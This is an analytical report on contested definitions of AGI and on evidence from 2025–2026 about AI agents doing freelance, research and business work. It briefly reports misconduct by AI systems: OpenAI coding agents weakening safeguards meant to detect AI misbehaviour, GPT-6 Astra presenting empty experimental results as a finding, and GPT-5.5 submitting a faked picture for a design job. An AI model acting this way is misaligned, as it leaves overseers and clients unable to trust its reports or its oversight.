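Majumdar also proves that no computer procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the same kind of theorem covers almost any interesting question about what programs do, such as whether they will ever give a wrong answer. Engineers still approve the software in autopilots, because they need an answer for one program and not for all of them.

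The definitions also conflict. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about these words because calling something art or a democracy both describes and evaluates it. When Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, for instance, their critics largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted.

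Aguilera Briones then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, the systems qualified as AGI under definitions based on task performance, but not under DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability profile or Chollet's measure of learning efficiency. Definitions based on economic value couldn't settle the question, because there was too little evidence about whether machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, and the evidence on learning efficiency is out of date now that leading models have nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. But newer evidence can't make the definitions agree in general, because they measure different things.

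The vagueness is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single date for AGI, but it doesn't make the idea empty. Russia is the largest country by area and India by population. Both rankings are facts, even though no measurement could settle which country is "really" the largest. Contested words also have clear cases. Political scientists argue over whether some countries are democracies, but not over Norway or North Korea.

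### If AGI arrived, would anything follow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical objection in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay they wrote for AI as Normal Technology soon after OpenAI released its o3 model. They accept that AI is becoming more capable and that a better version of o3 might meet some definitions of AGI, but they deny that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses, governments or safety researchers any reason to act.

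Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Manhattan Project scientists could be certain they had succeeded because the bomb exploded, and it affected the war almost at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that the arrival of AGI won't be obvious and that its effects won't be sudden, because companies will have to develop products, train staff and reorganize, which took decades with electricity and computers.

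They also think that each common way of defining AGI has a fatal flaw. OpenAI defines it as outperforming people at valuable work, but that depends as much on the world as on the machine. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients. Other definitions require real understanding, but nobody can observe the inside of a model well enough to check for it. If researchers use test scores instead, developers will train for the tests.

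Narayanan and Kapoor's most useful distinction is between capability and power. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes both proving theorems and ordering materials. Proving a theorem depends only on the system's ability, but ordering materials also requires somebody to give it an account. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep control by withholding such permission. This relies on companies choosing to withhold it, and Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools is a reason to doubt that every company will.

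The essay is more convincing about definitions than about the speed of change. The vagueness of "AGI" is no evidence that AI will spread slowly, since a technology can spread quickly even if its name is vague. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that AI might learn to improve itself without limit, which could cause some sudden effects, and they want early warning of it. Some of their examples are also out of date. They wrote that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its demonstration video showed the model booking a tennis court while it worked on other things. A company's own video is weak evidence of reliability, but agents that make bookings are now ordinary products.

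### The drive to the Bay Area

In June 2026 Irving answered complaints about vagueness by describing a drive from Los Angeles to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. For most of the drive, "the Bay Area" is a clear destination. It becomes too vague only when the driver gets close and has to choose between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, and might wonder whether Gilroy, to the south, counts at all.

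The comparison explains why people argue more about the definition of AGI as the machines improve, which critics tend to hold against the idea. In 1997 nobody needed an exact definition to see that Deep Blue wasn't AGI. Today's models meet some definitions and fail others, so the differences between the definitions have begun to matter.

But the Bay Area is small compared with the length of the drive, and the definitions of AGI are much further apart. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that AGI had arrived by 2023, while Aguilera Briones cites an older survey in which experts gave even odds that machines would have automated all labor by 2116. Those dates are 26 and 119 years after 1997, when Gubrud first used the term. If the near edge of the Bay Area were Bakersfield, about 110 miles from Los Angeles, the far edge on the same scale would be about 500 miles from Los Angeles, well beyond San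 Francisco. A driver who said only "the Bay Area" would then give little idea of when they would arrive.

Unlike a car, whose abilities all arrive together, an AI system can far exceed human level in mathematics and still be unable to find the coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

Another difficulty with Irving's analogy is that we already know the Bay Area exists. Spanish explorers also had a clear idea of El Dorado, the legendary city of gold, while they were far away, and it became harder to pin down as they traveled because it wasn't there. Growing vagueness is therefore consistent with both a real destination and an imaginary one. But the explorers never found any part of El Dorado, while AI researchers have made partial progress, which favors Irving's analogy. A single model now does work that once needed many separate programs.

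A related reply is that many useful words are vague. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, but a 30-year-old is certainly an adult. When legislators need an exact line, they draw different ones for different purposes. Many American states let people drive at 16, vote at 18 and buy alcohol at 21.

This is a good answer to anyone who says that a word without an exact boundary means nothing. It is a weaker defense of "AGI", because age is a single number, while definitions of AGI involve learning, wages, test scores and robots. A forecaster could still borrow the lawmakers' method and draw a separate line for each purpose.

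### Two announcements in four days

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and thought most people would place the threshold at the previous model, Astra or the next one.

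Huxiu points out that his colleagues had given different answers within the previous ten days. Altman said that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there.

On September 6, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was congratulating OpenAI on Astra, which it had trained on Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. Huang could still be right, but his financial interest is a good reason to ask what he meant.

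Huang had been more specific in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. He said that it already could and that AGI had therefore been achieved, but added that the company need not stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang didn't mention this test in September. The analyst Gil Luria told her that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this would remain "a hypothetical" until somebody did it.

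The AI critic Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". But Forrester accuses Marcus of unfairly making his standard harder to meet. He had helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult, and he now pointed to ten much harder tasks from a bet, some of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. The accusation has some merit, since few well-educated adults could pass all ten.

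ARC Prize was more careful. It called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but declined to call it AGI. These positions are consistent because ARC Prize had measured the change without having to settle what "AGI" means.

The AGI Society, which runs the field's main conference, tried to settle the matter by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, but The Next Web reported that Brockman was using OpenAI's own, "systems generally smarter than humans". That isn't the charter's definition, so reports disagree even about which definition he used.

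The Society's comparison gave no overall verdict, because it found no generally accepted test for AGI. The results it collected fall into three groups:

- **Nearly perfect scores.** Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and did about as well on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted set-up.
- **Partial success.** It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, 57.2% on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.
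- **No direct test.** For Turing's imitation game, the Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. The same was true of the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain.

The Society also separated what Astra had done from what OpenAI had done. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to put it into a form a computer could check. The proof is therefore evidence mainly for the claim that OpenAI has AGI, which is separate from the claim that Astra is AGI.

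Investors hardly reacted to the word. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a data-center company closely tied to OpenAI, rose 15%. Luria thought traders were responding to OpenAI's having regained the lead. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices are a poor signal and that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better one. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real rates by about one point. If investors expected growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%, but Astra barely moved them. That is evidence about how much growth investors expect from AI, which is a separate question from whether AI can do the work.

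Axios reported that OpenAI judged Astra to have reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that the model could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and limited the strongest of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. This decision didn't depend on the word "AGI," so a capability threshold can be a reason to act as long as it describes a particular capability.

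### A contract that turned on the word

Until April 2026, a finding that OpenAI had achieved AGI could have moved billions of dollars. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity. When it took Microsoft's money, it insisted on the AGI clause described in section 1. Microsoft could profit from OpenAI's technology up to that point, but AGI itself would be too important to belong to one company. The terms changed several times:

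| Terms | Who or what would decide that OpenAI had AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Original clause | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| Added in 2023 | A system able to earn around $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts, after OpenAI declared it | How long OpenAI shared its revenue with Microsoft |
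| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing: the license runs to 2032 and the payments to 2030 |

Each of the first three methods had a weakness. OpenAI's board stood to gain from the answer. A profit test measures how well a product sells. An expert panel is more independent, but its members would still have needed a definition.

The October 2025 terms came with a restructuring that gave Microsoft a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI announced that it would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the rate was 20%. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a reason to want a late one.

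On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, they replaced the arrangement with one in which the payments were capped and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. OpenAI said that the new terms offered "greater predictability". They also benefited OpenAI by making Microsoft's license non-exclusive and letting OpenAI sell its products through other cloud companies.

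The history of the clause complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody can act on a declaration of AGI. For years, such a declaration could have changed who owned what. But those consequences came from the contract, not from anything the technology would do on the day of the announcement, and the two companies with the most money at stake eventually chose fixed dates instead. The term was removed from the contract four months before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

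Governments can't resolve the vagueness through negotiation so easily. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that it is "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. Legislators can still regulate a particular ability, such as breaking into computer systems, or a particular use, as the EU's AI Act mostly does.

### Taking the word away

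We can sort the objections by replacing "AGI" with a plain description and seeing which ones remain. "Astra is AGI" might become "Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games". Gopnik's objection that the term is a slogan doesn't apply to this description. The description also meets most of Majumdar's demands, because ARC Prize specified the games, the scoring and the limits. The rival definitions that Aguilera Briones compares no longer matter. These objections are good reasons to distrust the label, but they don't count against what the system did.

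Objections to the evidence still apply after the change. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI confuse high test scores with flexibility in the real world. Bender goes further and says that claims about a model's capabilities extrapolate from a limited set of tests, and are unsupported unless somebody can explain how the model produces its answers. Requiring an explanation is too strict, because doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain for decades before John Vane explained how in 1971. But she is right about extrapolation. Success at games isn't evidence that a system can run a hospital ward, just as a trial of aspirin for headaches isn't evidence that it cures malaria.

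Extrapolating from test scores is mostly unnecessary when a model produces the work people want. Mathematicians want proofs, and OpenAI's model produced one about the Navier–Stokes equations that a computer could check. That proof is still poor evidence of whether the model can do other work, such as bookkeeping.

The vagueness also doesn't undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption, which doesn't depend on what "general AI" means. A hospital could take twenty years to reorganize around a system whose abilities nobody disputes. Cost could also slow adoption. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he didn't think it mattered whether systems counted as AGI. The article suggests that the cost per task may matter far more. An employer can measure that cost and count the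 system's mistakes by giving it some of the work.

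## What do today's general-purpose systems do when given real work?

Companies and researchers gave AI systems a great deal of real work in 2026 and recorded the results, which ranged from work that would have seemed impossible a few years earlier to work that would be unacceptable from a new intern. One model put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Another, assigned to redesign a bathroom, submitted a faked picture.

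### What people hand over

Most requests to chatbots are small. In mid-2025 OpenAI's economists found that nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, and only about 4% of messages were about programming.

People give agents longer jobs. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, but people also use it to draft documents, analyze data and coordinate with colleagues. OpenAI sorted this work by department and found that engineering and coding made up over a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex. Someone in finance or marketing who once had to ask a programmer for help could now get a small program from an agent. A forecaster who had listed that person's tasks beforehand would probably have missed this, because writing software wasn't one of them.

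Agents are also much less common than chatbots. The Next Web puts Codex use at roughly 17% among organizations and under 1% among individuals. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, but OpenAI sells it and didn't address whether it encourages employees to use it.

Clients still hire people as well. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours.

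Usage figures show what people try to do with AI systems, but they can't show how much of that work the systems could finish, because a request counts the same whether the answer was excellent or useless.

### Freelance projects, judged as a client would judge them

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real projects that professionals had already completed. The researchers gathered the 240 projects, worth about $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

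The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce everything the client ordered. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

One client, for example, had an engagement ring with a rectangular stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone, which is pointed at both ends. The job called for a 3D model of the new ring and realistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, made a much better ring than earlier models had. But on closer inspection, the prongs that hold the stone had a crude rounded shape. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* rates the design as unprofessional, and the project failed.

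Mazeika and colleagues found that a few projects passed even in 2025, mostly in audio, images and writing. Agents could, for instance, separate a song's vocals from the accompaniment as well as the professional had. The most common problem in the failed projects was work below a professional standard, followed by incomplete or malformed files.

The best score then rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

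| Published | Best model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

The last score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects.

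The rise came from both better models and improvements that the Center for AI Safety made to the software around them for the July tests. Each agent had a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that acted as a demanding client. The second agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for changes. This helped because agents tend to overrate their own work.

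A rough calculation shows what the rise could mean for a client. The projects were worth an average of $600 each, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on an attempt. If every attempt had cost the full $150, each success would have cost

$150 ÷ 0.158 = $949,

which is more than the freelancer charged. With the same budget and a success rate of 41.3%, a success would cost $363. Most attempts cost less than the limit, and the successful projects may not be of average value, so the true figures could be quite different. Neither figure includes the time it takes to find out which projects have succeeded.

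That checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with the human evaluators about earlier models, whose projects passed around 3% of the time. The judge then passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people passed only 6.25%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be used to track progress, but a client who relied on it would have accepted many projects that the human evaluators rejected.

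The bathroom project shows what a judge can miss. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a new plan and realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to discover this, and agents were still weak at using that kind of software.

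Researchers often rate an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. This works fairly well for programming, but on the freelance projects, success didn't fall as the human working time rose. Models finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music or trying out a real-time video game. Erdil's warning that human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty therefore applies to paid work too.

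### Research tasks at OpenAI

Freelancers work from a stranger's written brief, whereas people inside a company hand work to someone who already knows the project, and they can step in when it goes wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

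OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they hand over. This could matter a great deal. Suppose agents finish 80% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and never improve:

- If 20% of the tasks are routine, the agents finish 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% of them.
- If researchers learn to delegate better, and half the tasks are routine, the agents finish 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%.

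So the success rate could nearly double without any change in the agents. The agents probably improved too, since scores on the Remote Labor Index, where nobody could choose easier projects, rose steeply over the same period. But OpenAI's figures measure how well its staff and agents work together, so they don't isolate what the agents can do.

Agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Between August 1 and October 18, they succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs a finished model and serves it to users. Training a large model can take weeks, and monitoring it means watching for signs that it is going wrong, much as an autopilot compares measurements with what they should be. Serving code has to fit in with a large amount of existing software. Engineers can test that code, so a checkable result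 is evidently not enough to make a task easy for an agent.

OpenAI's measure counts only tasks that an agent finished without help, so the other 75% of the serving-code tasks, which Udinmwen (2026) describes as failures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, may include some where the agent was useful. If an agent wrote nearly all the code but a researcher had to correct one mistake, the task would not count, though the agent might still have saved the researcher an afternoon.

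OpenAI's researchers behave as if the agents are useful. In October, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost a customer $2,400, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Long running times could simply mean that the agents were slow or kept trying approaches that failed. A survey of 101 people is better evidence of the agents' value, although the question was hypothetical. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents.

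The same researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' judgment. In interviews, they said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce important insights about training for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

Anthropic uses a slightly different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led", which it estimates rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. In one case, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to put the new version into use. The 26% estimate is based partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a weakness because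 AI systems tend to judge AI work too kindly.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. It had no comparison group of researchers working without AI, so other causes could explain it. Progress may also have been slower on research with less clear goals. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that AI can't yet automate AI research.

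Agents can also do harm while they work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to detect bad behavior by AI. A success rate doesn't include side effects like this, so a manager deciding how closely to watch an agent needs to know about them as well as the success rate.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Because the tasks came from their own work, the staff who set them knew exactly what a good result looked like. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another.

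In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), work by the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on the grading list. That doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the tasks. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision, and somebody would then have had to find and correct the mistakes. The items a model got right may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning a topic into an experiment that somebody could run.

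One failure came when GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs ended before the model under test had given any answer. A careful researcher would have noticed the empty results, raised the limit and started again. GPT-6 Astra instead presented the empty results as an important finding about what those models could do. The code ran and the percentages were presumably correct, so a check for technical errors would have found nothing wrong.

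In another task, Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style and had many examples to learn from. It crammed in so much information that the point was hard to find. An Epoch designer given the same assignment drew a simple chart. The designer didn't need to be told to leave most of the information out, because a designer who has worked there for a while knows to do that.

Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch's researchers removed chart-making from the test and now partly automate it in their daily work. Hong and colleagues think other tasks will follow as models reach the necessary standard. If they are right, a model could improve for a long time with little effect on the office and then take over a task quite suddenly, because a person still has to find what is missing when a model meets only 90% of the requirements.

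*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported results for newer models. Again, none of the six met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analyzed a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

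Hong found the same weaknesses in several research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes self-correction difficult because they are unlikely to revise a draft they already rate highly.

Models sometimes do very well even without precise instructions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who writes about using AI, describes asking Fable 5.2 to make "the most impressive thing" he could share with his readers and telling it to be "amazingly clever". The model produced a video with a twist ending, without any feedback from him along the way. Mollick judged the video to be roughly at the level of a human expert.

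Mollick's request was far vaguer than Epoch's request for a graphic, but many different videos could have satisfied him, while Epoch wanted something that fitted a particular style and made a particular point. A vague request is easy to meet if the person will be happy with anything good, but hard if they have definite requirements they haven't written down, as is usual in an office.

### A shop and a theorem

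Unlike Epoch's tasks, which end when somebody hands in a chart or an article, running a business is ongoing, and the person in charge has to deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. An AI-run shop in San Francisco reportedly lost about $62,000 in four months.

The loss is only weak evidence that the AI is a bad manager, because new shops often lose money at first. A fair comparison would give a human manager a similar shop and the same budget. But the shop illustrates why a role is harder than the tasks in it. A language model can easily suggest a price for a candle, but the manager has to wait weeks to see whether the price was right, while the shop pays rent and unsold candles take up shelf space. Even then the manager can't be sure, because sales also depend on the weather, the season and the shop next door, and nobody can run the same month again with a different price.

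A journalist at the technology newsletter Platformer tried a similar step from task to role. The journalist first built an agent that took assignments from an editor and wrote one section of the newsletter, and the experiment went "pretty well". About six months later, in Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, the journalist gave Fable 5 the bigger job of replacing the boss. Unlike a section writer, who has a subject and an editor to catch mistakes, the boss has to decide which subjects are worth covering, and readers may take months to show that they disagree.

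Anthropic reports that its newest models formalized Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles's proof, published in 1995, runs to more than 100 pages and relies on a great deal of earlier work. Formalizing it means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check, including the steps that mathematicians skip because they find them obvious.

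This is an enormous job, but the goal is clear. If a step is wrong, the checking program rejects it within moments, and the model can try another without doing any harm. The work doesn't depend on anyone's taste or require waiting for customers. The model could fail thousands of times in an afternoon and still finish with a correct proof, whereas a thousand bad orders would bankrupt a shopkeeper.

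AI systems have also made discoveries in mathematics, beyond formalizing known proofs, and the same kind of checking can help with that work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, described in section 7, is an example. Finding the argument was open-ended, since nobody could tell the internal model which idea would work. But the question was precise, and once the model had an answer, the computer check that GPT-6 Astra prepared could establish whether it was right.

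Mathematicians still find mistakes in publicly released AI work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs and summaries of the model's reasoning. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts that day and made further corrections later in the month, The Rundown AI reports.

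Those corrections show that AI can produce mathematics faster than people can comfortably check it. They also show how well mathematical errors can be traced, since OpenAI could identify the faulty argument and everything that relied on it within a day. No such procedure can separate bad decisions from bad luck when a shop loses $62,000.

### Which job descriptions fit

Today's systems do best when the goal is clear and a person or program can quickly check whether they have reached it. They do worse when the requirements are unwritten, as in Epoch's graphic, or when the consequences take months to appear. There is less evidence for the second weakness, because few people have put an AI system in charge of anything for that long. OpenAI's serving code and Mollick's video are exceptions to this pattern.

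In mathematics, current models match Amodei's "powerful AI" more closely than the other job descriptions in section 5. They prove unsolved theorems, as his definition requires, but they are less consistent about asking for clarification, which it also requires. Claude asked before it put the repaired pipeline into use, but GPT-6 Astra didn't stop to ask about the empty results in its experiment and probably didn't recognize that there was anything to ask about.

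The "drop-in remote worker" fits less well. An agent can now finish about two fifths of a varied set of freelance projects, up from one in forty a year earlier. But Aschenbrenner's worker would also join a company and learn how it does things, and Epoch's tests suggest that the models fall short at this. Mollick thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, but he defines AGI as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He notes that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

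OpenAI's agents also fall short of the "superhuman coder" in *AI 2027*, which can do any coding task that the best engineer does, because they needed help with three quarters of the serving-code tasks. PASTA, Karnofsky's hypothetical system for automating science, is further away, because people still choose most of the problems and supply many of the ideas. But researchers have credited Codex with insights into training, and providing such insights is a small part of what PASTA would do.

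Drexler's picture of AI as a collection of services fits the current division of work better than the picture of a single artificial employee. Epoch has AI make a basic chart, and OpenAI has it monitor a training run. In each case, AI provides a limited service with a limited result, and a person decides what to do with that result.

Most of the work in these tests would count as "supervised" under the FAA's categories for cockpit automation, since a person still has to watch the machine. Epoch's basic charts are closer to "alternative" automation, which needs no constant watching. The agent in the shop had a role that required something close to "autonomous" automation, since there was no manager to take over when it met a situation it couldn't handle.

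## How can a vague capability be turned into a claim that can be tested?

Suppose a forecaster tells a hospital that AI will soon "handle discharge letters", the summaries that tell a family doctor what happened to a patient on the ward. Two years later, one doctor thinks the forecast came true because software drafts every letter. Another thinks it failed because she has to correct every draft. They agree on the facts but not on what the forecast meant. Forecasters prevent such arguments by writing resolution criteria before anyone knows the result. These criteria state what must happen for the forecast to count as having come true.

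### The parts of a testable claim

A testable version of the forecast needs at least eight parts. The details here are invented:

| Part | The forecast about letters |
|---|---|
| Task | Write the discharge letter for an adult patient on a general ward |
| Conditions and tools | The ward's real notes, test results and drug charts, however messy |
| Standard of comparison | The hospital's junior doctors, writing letters for the same patients |
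| Success rate | Free of serious errors at least as often as the doctors' letters, over 1,000 patients |
| Cost | At most $3 per letter, including any checking |
| Human help | None |
| Judge | Three senior doctors from another hospital, who don't know who wrote which letter |
| Date | December 31, 2028 |

Changing one part of the forecast can change whether it is right, even when the software stays the same. Suppose the software makes a serious error, such as leaving out a drug allergy, in 4% of letters, and the junior doctors do so in 3%. The forecast is then wrong. It would have been right if it had required only that 95% of letters be free of serious errors, or if it had allowed a doctor to check each letter and those checks caught three quarters of the errors, lowering the rate to 1%. But if each check takes six minutes and the doctor costs $60 an hour, checking adds $6 per letter and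 exceeds the cost limit.

The number of trials also matters. A system that makes a serious error in 3% of letters has about a 5% chance of writing 100 in a row without one (0.97^100), so a short, perfect demonstration is weak evidence that a system is reliable.

Real results also depend on the test setup and the standard applied. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the software around it. On one task, two of the models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for contractors but not its standard for employees. Testers also often leave out cost, which *Defining AI Agents* lists as a weakness of existing evaluations because the cost of running an agent varies with the software and the amount of text it processes.

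The choice of judge is easy to overlook. Aguilera Briones argues that people should look at who wrote a definition and who profits from it, as they would with a safety standard written by the company it regulates. The company's definition could still be good, but someone else should decide whether its product meets it.

### A model Ferrari and a Pulitzer Prize

Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to precisely worded questions, has one of the best-known sets of criteria for general AI. Its main question requires a single system that can do four things:

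- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio and try hard to expose the machine.
- Given suitable robot hardware and ordinary instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- It answers at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a large academic and professional exam, and 90% on average.
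- It solves at least 90% of a set of programming problems, of the kind employers use in interviews, on the first try.

The system also has to be unified enough to do things like explain its exam answers or describe its progress on the car, which rules out a bundle of four narrow programs.

Strangers could mostly agree on whether a machine had met these criteria, but not on whether it was "human-level AI". However, the question can't be resolved until the last of the four abilities arrives, which may well be the one needed for the car task. A system that did most of a country's office work but couldn't handle small screws reliably would leave the question open. The chance of meeting all four criteria by a given date also can't be higher than the chance of meeting the hardest one. People easily forget this, as research on the conjunction fallacy shows.

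Criteria can also go out of date. An easier Metaculus question, on "weakly general" AI, refers to the type of Turing test a chatbot would have to pass to win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that stopped around 2019. A forecaster who relies on an outside test therefore needs a rule for what happens if the test changes or disappears.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, used a longer list for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Seven of their ten tasks require skill but not genius:

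1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for somebody who isn't a programmer.
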